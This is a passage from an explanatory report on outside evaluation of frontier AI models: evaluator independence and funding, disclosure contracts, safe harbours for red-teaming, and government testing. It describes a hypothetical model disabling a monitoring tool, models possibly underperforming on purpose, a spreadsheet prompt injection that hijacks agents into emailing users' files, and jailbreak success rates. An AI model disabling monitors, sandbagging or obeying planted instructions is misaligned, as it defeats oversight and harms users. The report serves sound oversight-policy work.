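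Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought the agreements might well satisfy the White House Accord. He was troubled that OpenAI had cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and hoped the pilot would lead to the promised access. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's approved list caused particular concern because the company had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders. On 1 October, it confirmed that it had parted ways with Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

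Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, although talking to METR was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

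Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports on a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies in which the three researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly about safety.

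OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond the matters in the letter, and that the researchers were not dismissed for raising safety concerns. They said OpenAI forgives mistakes made in good faith and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, in which the company declined to discuss the individual cases further.

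Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and Korbak says he never received written reasons. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and METR was among the four groups that signed agreements six weeks later.

The effect on other employees may last longer. Evaluators rely on staff to tell them which records exist and what is missing from them. An employee who has heard Korbak's account may decide it's safer to say little, even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing him. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator, which wouldn't require discussing the three cases.

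## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they assess?

Apollo Research needs OpenAI's approval before it questions the company's staff, and METR can test an unreleased Anthropic model only if Anthropic lets it. A developer may also choose the evaluator, pay it, give it free use of models, later hire its staff, or control what it publishes. The evaluator's staff may also own shares in the company. Any of these ties can make a report too favourable without anyone lying.

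### How an honest report becomes too kind

Suppose an evaluator finds that Larch, the invented model, switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 test runs. The evaluator could call this rare or alarming, run 500 more tests or stop there, and put the finding in the summary or on page 40. An honest person could defend any of these choices, but an evaluator with something to lose may keep choosing in the developer's favour.

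The choice of evaluator can bias the result before any test begins. If three evaluators honestly differ in how strict they are, Larch's developer can hire the one with the mildest past reports. Even if that evaluator writes exactly what it believes, readers won't learn what the other two would have written.

Payment can compromise an evaluator's independence mostly because the evaluator wants the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in his interview with CNBC whether an auditor would lose its business after an unfavourable report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, raised a similar concern about evaluators' contracts with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An evaluator that gets most of its income from Larch's developer might decide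 that 3 runs in 200 are too few to justify a difficult meeting.

Free model use can make an evaluator dependent on a developer, just as cash can. METR reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that relied on such gifts could lose several unrelated projects if it fell out with a developer. The size of the gift may also determine whether the evaluator can afford an extra 500 test runs.

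Shares and job prospects can affect an individual evaluator's independence. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, point out that some evaluators will have come from AI companies and may be unable to sell their shares for some time. Such an evaluator might, in good faith, demand stronger evidence for a damaging explanation than for a harmless one. Someone who hopes to work for Larch's developer may want to seem reasonable to its managers.

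Evaluators depend on developers for continued access to models, and this may be the hardest tie to remove. Developers were involved in 12 of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, says a developer removed him from a red-teaming project after he took his concerns to a board. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), he complains that outside evaluators have no contract or rights, and no guarantee that anyone will replace them if a developer drops them.

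METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face breach, but it says the hope of future invitations affected some drafting decisions. METR may be right that the public benefits more from an evaluator that keeps its access than from one harsher report. But METR could make the same argument whenever it has unwelcome findings to publish.

A developer that controls publication can bias the public record even if every published report is accurate. If Larch's developer approves favourable reports within a day and argues over critical ones for three months, readers deciding whether to use the model will see mostly favourable reports.

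### What OpenAI's contracts cover

In November 2025, OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Under these terms, an evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication, provided it does not disclose confidential information without advance written permission and OpenAI approves the use in writing before any publication or disclosure.

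The agreement defines confidential information very broadly, to include what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products and technology, the terms of the agreement, and the evaluator's own work product. It makes exceptions for information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it properly received from someone else. A new finding about a model would normally meet none of these exceptions, so it would be confidential.

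The excerpts also protect "non-public models" and everything they produce. This category includes any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. If Larch's developer used the same wording, launching Larch would remove the launch version from the category, but a helpful-only version would stay in it because the developer would never release it. The developer would therefore have the most control over results from the version evaluators need to measure dangerous abilities.

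One excerpt, which seems to come from an agreement with researchers, is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but that is still a long time to delay a warning about a language model. Researchers may publish non-commercial results from a publicly available version. They may also disclose what a law or court requires, though they must try to limit the disclosure.

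OpenAI gives sensible reasons for these terms. Non-disclosure agreements let it share information it would otherwise keep from evaluators, and it says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An accuracy review can catch mistakes, such as a test run with the wrong settings. OpenAI also lists reports it has allowed evaluators to publish, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1.

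But the published clauses don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval, or set a deadline for its decision. A company acting in good faith could spend weeks disputing whether "alarming" accurately describes 3 runs in 200. Readers can't tell from the list of published reports how many others OpenAI blocked or softened, and the confidentiality terms would probably stop an evaluator from telling anyone.

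OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, as direct payment, credits for using its models or both, though some decline. It states that "No payment is ever contingent on the results of a third party assessment." This policy rules out the crudest conflict of interest, a bonus for a favourable verdict, but it doesn't guarantee a critical evaluator another contract or the chance to test the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given some embedded evaluators stronger publication rights, which the payment policy doesn't cover.

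### Donors, clients and investors

METR avoids developers' money by relying on donations. CNBC reports that in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors that October, more than the contributions METR recorded for the whole year.

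METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclosing any conflicts it can't remove. These rules are stricter than OpenAI's promise about payment. But the ban on employees' donations, as worded, wouldn't exclude a donor who owns shares in a developer and works elsewhere.

In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR's funding ultimately depended on Anthropic shares connected to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos reported the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not checked it. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife donated up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic to a non-profit vehicle, a stake that would be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in their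 foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who heads the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

The allegation doesn't show that money from those shares reached METR, or that any donor influenced a finding. Evaluators that depend on donations still face a difficulty, because a foundation with shares in a developer has more to give away when that developer does well, even if nobody profits personally. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of this philanthropy depends on two stock-market listings.

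Evaluators can at least let readers see how concentrated their funding is. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Support us* page, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but readers who know about it can look for a second opinion from a group with different donors.

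Different donors may be hard to find. Several evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on catastrophic AI risks. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked them for these ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum and found the same names recurring. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, another organisation the paper discusses, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropic group.

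Bak-Coleman's criticism identifies two influences that could bias reports in opposite directions. Past work for OpenAI might make an evaluator too trusting of the company, while a donor worried about human extinction might prefer evaluators who take that danger seriously. Shared donors could also lead evaluators to study rogue AI agents and neglect everyday harms such as discrimination. None of this makes a particular result wrong, but agreement between groups that share donors, advisers and assumptions is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups.

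Commercial evaluators may want to keep the companies they assess as customers. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, citing the urgency of the work, but thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is large enough to survive losing this contract, but it may want other work from Anthropic. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Its investors presumably expect growth, which could make it reluctant to lose a large customer.

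METR's recent work suggests that an unpaid evaluator can publish unwelcome findings. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The finding was awkward for a company about to list its shares, though some investors may have welcomed evidence of faster progress. Anthropic still made redactions, even though METR had refused payment.

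### Evidence from accounting and pollution audits

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. Enron then collapsed, destroying thousands of jobs and pensions. We can't tell from a single scandal how much of the audit's failure was due to the fees, but Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards conclusions that managers like.

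A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence. Certain factories there had to have their pollution measured by private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 factories to it. They published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

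In the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter. The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit, and factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial can't show exactly how much each one contributed.

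Random assignment and central payment could also work for language models, since neither depends on what the auditor measures. Repeat checks could work for some tests. If Larch's developer keeps the same checkpoint and testing software, a second team can check whether Larch switched off the monitor in about 3 of 200 runs. But no measurement could confirm METR's judgement that a rogue deployment was "plausible".

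Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder still, because it requires a correct answer to check their reports against. One could hide a known fault in a test model and reward evaluators who find it, but this would measure skill at finding planted faults, which may not resemble the faults that matter.

The trial also had conditions that AI evaluation mostly lacks. Factories had to accept an audit and the regulator received the results, while an AI developer can often decline an evaluator it dislikes. Gujarat already had enough auditors to assign at random, and they were measuring well-defined quantities. Many of them had been reporting false readings just below the legal limit, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators report false results. Similar reforms might therefore improve AI evaluation much less.

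### Remedies and the shortage of people

Koivula and Tlaie propose that an AI Assessment Fund, rather than the developers, choose and pay evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a sum they estimated in July 2025 at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. A fixed formula is important because a company that could cut its contribution after a harsh report could still influence the evaluators.

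Five companies would provide $50 million to $250 million a year at those rates. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough company audit costs $1 million or more, so the fund could pay for dozens of audits, but there might not be enough people to do them. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) suggested that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. METR then raised more than four times that amount, but Beth Barnes, its chief executive, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

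More money would help somewhat. Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that her organisation competes directly with developers for staff. A pooled fund could help evaluators offer better salaries, but at first it might only move the same few specialists from one evaluator to another.

Assigning evaluators at random has a similar problem. Suppose only four groups can test Larch for deception using its internals. If the fund excludes two because they tested Larch's predecessor and a third because its lead researcher owns shares in the developer, only one group is left and the assignment is no longer random. Until more groups are qualified, the fund could pick the evaluator from a short list and choose at random which of the developer's claims it checks. This would prevent the developer from steering the evaluator towards the claims with the strongest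 evidence.

Accreditation could increase or reduce the number of evaluators, depending on the entry requirements. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have strong internal security and a record in red-teaming. Security is essential, but requiring previous work on frontier models would favour groups that developers have already invited. A newcomer could instead start with a provisional licence and work alongside an experienced evaluator. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, wants governments to license evaluators because, he told CNBC, those that depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence would set a minimum standard, but evaluators would still be tempted to please developers if developers chose which licensed evaluator to hire.

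Cooling-off periods would reduce the supply of evaluators the most. A two-year ban on moving between developers and evaluators would have delayed the careers of people such as Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. It might also discourage young researchers who hope to work for a developer later from becoming evaluators. A narrower rule could let people change jobs freely but stop them from assessing a former employer for two years, or for as long as they hold its shares. A large organisation could follow this rule more easily than an embedded team of six.

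Some protections don't require more specialists. Koivula and Tlaie recommend a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Contracts could also set a deadline for publication reviews and limit the grounds for refusing approval. To address Labenz's complaint, they could require developers to give written reasons for ending an evaluator's access, and allow the evaluator to publish those reasons.

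## What can outsiders do without a developer's permission?

Outsiders who test a released model on their own avoid most of the ties that come with an invitation, and they can publish without the developer's approval. But they have less access than invited evaluators, and some of their tests may break the developer's rules.

### Public interfaces and open weights

A paying customer can send a model thousands of prompts, score the answers and repeat the test in other languages. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses that outside researchers found in released models. Safeguards failed when prompts used less common languages or persuasion. Some researchers removed a model's safety training through the developer's fine-tuning service.

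Outsiders can do much more with a model whose weights are open. They can run it on their own computers, read its activations and retrain it, which on a closed model would require AL3 access. The downloaded copy never changes, so another team can repeat the test exactly, and the developer can't end access by closing an account. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that most of this research used either Meta's Llama models, partly because of these advantages, or OpenAI's models, which were more widely used. Researchers often have to choose between a model they can examine in depth and one that millions of people rely on. Open models can also come with legal conditions. For example, Llama 2's licence ended if someone used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

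### Testing DeepSeek without DeepSeek

For *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR tested an open-weight reasoning model on another company's servers, without DeepSeek's involvement. METR gave the model 76 tasks, mostly in hacking, AI research and software engineering, and allowed up to 8 million tokens and ten hours per attempt. R1's 50 per cent time horizon was about 35 minutes, slightly longer than that of OpenAI's o1-preview, released six months earlier. On a separate set of six AI research problems, with 16 hours for each, R1 matched a human expert at the 28th percentile. METR found no significant evidence that R1 was more capable of acting autonomously than existing models.

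Working without DeepSeek made the test harder. R1 had no built-in way to use software tools, so METR told it to write commands as blocks of text. R1 sometimes invented the results of commands it had never run. DeepSeek's engineers might have known a better set-up. The hosting service was also unstable, and METR discarded about 3 per cent of runs because of timeouts. DeepSeek gave METR no assurances like those OpenAI later gave about GPT-5's training, and METR did not check whether R1 was underperforming on purpose.

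Some of the evaluation's limits came from METR itself. It could read R1's reasoning without anyone's permission, and it could have retrained the model to work better as an agent, which it thought might greatly improve the results. Less than a week of adjusting the software around R1 had already raised the model's scores on practice tasks. The 35-minute figure may be too low, so METR's reassuring conclusion is less secure.

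In June 2025, METR tested more DeepSeek models and some of Alibaba's Qwen models. It found that DeepSeek's latest models were about as capable as the best models of late 2024. METR's list of evaluations includes no later report that it produced without the developer's involvement.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a broader comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The largest gap was in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also built agents and planted malicious instructions in simulations. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek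 model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and the US Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests. DeepSeek's open weights make this possible, at least for the public benchmarks. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Outsiders can measure this without DeepSeek's help by prompting the models, but they would need its training records to find out whether DeepSeek intended it.

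CAISI continued this work in April 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

### Bans, lawsuits and other obstacles

Researchers may break a developer's terms of service by testing its closed model. A developer that forbids attempts to obtain harmful content also forbids outsiders to check whether its safeguards work. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests.

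Enforcement was often lax, but researchers reportedly lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its product plagiarised images, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost could quickly reach hundreds of dollars, and it also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

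Researchers responded to the threat of suspension by studying milder attacks or sharing serious findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among Longpre's co-authors and colleagues. It leaves out people who were too worried to start, so it can't show how much research the threat prevented.

A lawsuit is less likely than a ban but could cost far more. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or exceeds their authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting round technical locks on copyrighted work. It is unclear how these laws apply to a jailbreak, but the risk is real. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

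The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the computer fraud law, as CyberScoop reports. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and someone who tests a model for racial bias or bad medical advice may not count as a security researcher.

Developers can also change a closed model without telling anyone. Suppose a researcher finds on Monday that Larch recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, but on Thursday it no longer does. The developer may have fixed the fault or replaced the model, or the first answer may have been a rare one. Users often can't see which version they have, so the researcher may be unable to tell which happened.

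Large tests are also expensive. Five attempts at each of METR's 76 tasks could use about 3 billion tokens at METR's token limit, which would cost $30,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. METR also needed human results for comparison, and it collected 71 eight-hour attempts by experts at its AI research problems.

### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two commitments, which they call a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the tests as authorised under the computer fraud law, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. The developer can give up only its own claims, so a researcher could still face prosecution.

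Under the technical commitment, the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, would offer a transparent appeal and would restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the findings might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would test only permitted systems and avoid harming users. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

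A criminal can claim to be a researcher, which is a problem for developers. The proposed solution is to judge people by their conduct. Someone who sold a jailbreak would break the disclosure rules and lose the protection, and anything already illegal would stay illegal. This answer is convincing for the legal commitment, since a company's terms of service are unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

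It is less convincing for accounts. If Larch's developer leaves an account open during an appeal, and the user wants to make a pathogen, nobody can take back the model's answers if the appeal later fails. For such cases, universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, as Longpre and colleagues suggest. They would issue the access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has acted as a similar intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. However, advance approval brings back a gatekeeper. For research on bias or poor medical advice, where one bad answer to a tester does little damage, a fair appeal afterwards should be enough.

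### One flaw, from discovery to publication

A researcher with legal protection still needs to know where to report a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes standard reports, disclosure programmes and coordination between affected developers. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, cites the paper in support of its own safe harbour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could distribute reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3".

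Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, present software that does part of this job. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports.

Suppose a graduate student hides an instruction in a spreadsheet telling any AI agent that reads it to email the user's files to a stranger. She tests this on her own account with made-up files. The agent Larch follows the instruction in 14 of 20 attempts, and agents from two rival companies follow it in 9 and 4.

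An outsider reporting a flaw opens FLARE-AI's form, which starts with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She answers yes only to the second, and the form adds questions about possible attackers. If she had answered yes to the third, the form would have directed her to the proper authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Only six fields are compulsory, but she also gives the model version and says whether she used the app or the API, because developers need both details to fix a flaw.

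From the form's list of suggested recipients, she chooses the three developers and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. She leaves out public databases for now, because attackers might read about the flaw before anyone has fixed it. All four recipients get the same report. Without such a system, she would have had to find and complete several different forms. If she had told only Larch's developer, it might not have warned its competitors.

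Larch's developer reproduces the attack and adds a filter within three weeks, and one rival does the same in two months. The other rival replies that there is nothing to fix because its agent is supposed to follow instructions in documents. FLARE-AI can't settle this disagreement, but a coordination centre could set up an independent panel like the one that mediated disputes over reported AI flaws at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024.

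After 90 days, the student publishes her results and each company's response. She leaves out the wording of the instruction because one agent is still vulnerable. She has repeated the attack on Larch 20 times without success, but by the same 95 per cent bound used for red-teaming, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

Security researchers have tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, but its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to faster repairs. FLARE-AI does not store the reports, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

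### What developers offer now

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Developers now pay for some safety reports, but the kinds they pay for differ by company.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty in March for safety problems such as hidden instructions that hijack an agent. To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time. The student's attack on Larch would meet that requirement, but the attack that succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts would not, even though a 45 per cent chance of losing one's files is serious. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme but sometimes runs private contests for them. In 2024 it extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal.

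Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for universal jailbreaks in models with ASL-3 protections. The company's separate security bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, though it gives an email address for reporting them. Under the security bounty's rules, Anthropic generally presumes that researchers who follow its policy are acting in good faith, but it reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that companies not have that power, since a company could withdraw protection from someone whose findings it disliked.

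Google defines four kinds of prompt attack. Its bounty covers three of them, and the company handles harmful content through other channels. IBM's safe harbour covers only security research (IBM, 2025).

In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that any organisation using its platform can adopt. It covers attempts to bypass safeguards, and an organisation that adopts it can't decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively. However, adopting it doesn't expand the set of systems that researchers may test. HackerOne names General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence as organisations that offer safe harbour for security research, but it doesn't name any AI developer that has adopted the new version. A researcher who finds that Larch gives women worse career advice therefore has much less to rely on than one who finds a way to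 hijack an agent, who may be paid for the finding.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Most of these proposals come from software security, where companies also used to threaten people who reported flaws. Over three decades, the industry developed rules for reporting flaws privately, fixing them and then publishing them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders makes companies release fixes much faster. That is a good reason to try the same approach with language models, though not all of it will transfer.

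Engineers can usually identify the cause of an ordinary software flaw and check that they have removed it, but a language model may fail in only some attempts, for reasons nobody can identify. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, made this point at a 2024 workshop, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog. She thought this difference made harm from AI systems harder to prevent.

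At the same workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that when he tested ordinary software, he had rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. With AI flaws, he mostly wrote a paper and put it online. A flaw in a model's API also affects every company that has built a product on that model, and he didn't know which of them to tell.

Software security also has a shared catalogue that gives each flaw a number, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. The catalogue contains very few flaws in machine learning systems, and OpenAI's policy for assigning these numbers excludes jailbreaks and other model safety problems.

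The 90-day delay is also less useful for open-weight models. When a company fixes ordinary software, most users want the update because the flaw puts them at risk. If Larch's weights were public and someone found a way to make it design malware, the developer could release a safer version, but a criminal who had the old one would have no reason to switch.

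## What do governments test, and what does the law require?

Without a developer's permission, researchers can usually test only released models. Government institutes also test unreleased models, but in Britain and the United States they need the developer's agreement. Legislators have begun to require some outside checks. So far, most of their laws require developers to publish safety plans, and few require outside testing before a model's release.

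### The British and American institutes

The British government founded what is now UK AISI in 2023, and the United States soon followed with an institute later renamed CAISI. Neither can legally demand a model or stop a release. CAISI, part of NIST, has recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

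The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These provide for evaluations before release and research on AI security, according to NIST's announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can also test models after release, and developers may give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements therefore allow the kind of access that SecureBio lacked when it tested GPT-5.5, but the developer chooses which version to provide.

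The institutes' main advantage over private evaluators is access to classified expertise. Suppose that Larch, the invented model, explains how to shape a component of a nuclear weapon. A private physicist may have no lawful way to check the explanation, whereas a government weapons scientist can compare it with secret designs. In November 2024, the American institute formed a task force with defence, energy and intelligence agencies to draw on such knowledge. However, an institute can't publish this kind of comparison, so the public has to trust its verdict.

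Both institutes give developers details that would be dangerous to publish, such as working jailbreaks. UK AISI also publishes results for named models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but CAISI has become less open. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped releasing reports on the safety of certain AI systems, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press article published by América TeVé.

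The same article reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others expect the closer connection to bring the institute more attention and money. The article gives no example of an altered finding. But CAISI already needs developers' goodwill to get their models, and political supervision could give it another reason to keep an unwelcome result private.

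In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. The order calls for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, 2026, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*). A month is still longer than METR had for GPT-5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Without those details, outsiders could not tell how hard the test was if Larch's developer claimed to have passed it.

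In October, CAISI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during training and evaluation, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies advise developers to let AI agents contact only approved network addresses, to have outside auditors assess the controls, and to share near misses with the government.

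### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model normally qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must evaluate and red-team the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

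The Act allows developers to do this testing themselves. The Commission can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an API or to the source code. It may do this if it lacks the information to judge whether a developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. The Act doesn't require such an evaluation before release.

The requirement for outside testing is in the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves.

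The Code lets a developer skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that already meets the Code's conditions. This saves effort on minor updates, but the developer itself makes the comparison. The second is when the developer searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Since few groups can do this work, developers could plausibly use this exception often.

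Under the Code, evaluators should receive enough access, information and time to do the work properly. This can include access to activations, gradients, the chain of thought and a helpful-only version of the model, but only "as appropriate". If an evaluator asks for activations and the developer thinks the security risk is too high, the Code's wording doesn't settle the dispute.

After release, signatories must also offer suitable outside researchers free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. They may not sue or ban these researchers for work that follows the Code's rules. This protection is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it covers only researchers whom the developer has accepted.

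A developer can avoid these commitments by not signing and showing another way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### California, New York and Illinois

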